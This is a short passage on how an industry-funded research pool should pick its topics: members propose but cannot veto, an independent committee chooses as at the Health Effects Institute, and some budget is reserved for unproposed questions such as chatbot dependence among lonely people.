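Members of a pool know which problems are urgent, so they should be able to propose topics but not veto them. If members can veto topics, the pool will tend to avoid questions whose answers could hurt their sales, such as whether their chatbots make lonely people more dependent. An independent committee should choose the projects, as at the Health Effects Institute, and set aside part of the budget for topics that no member proposed.
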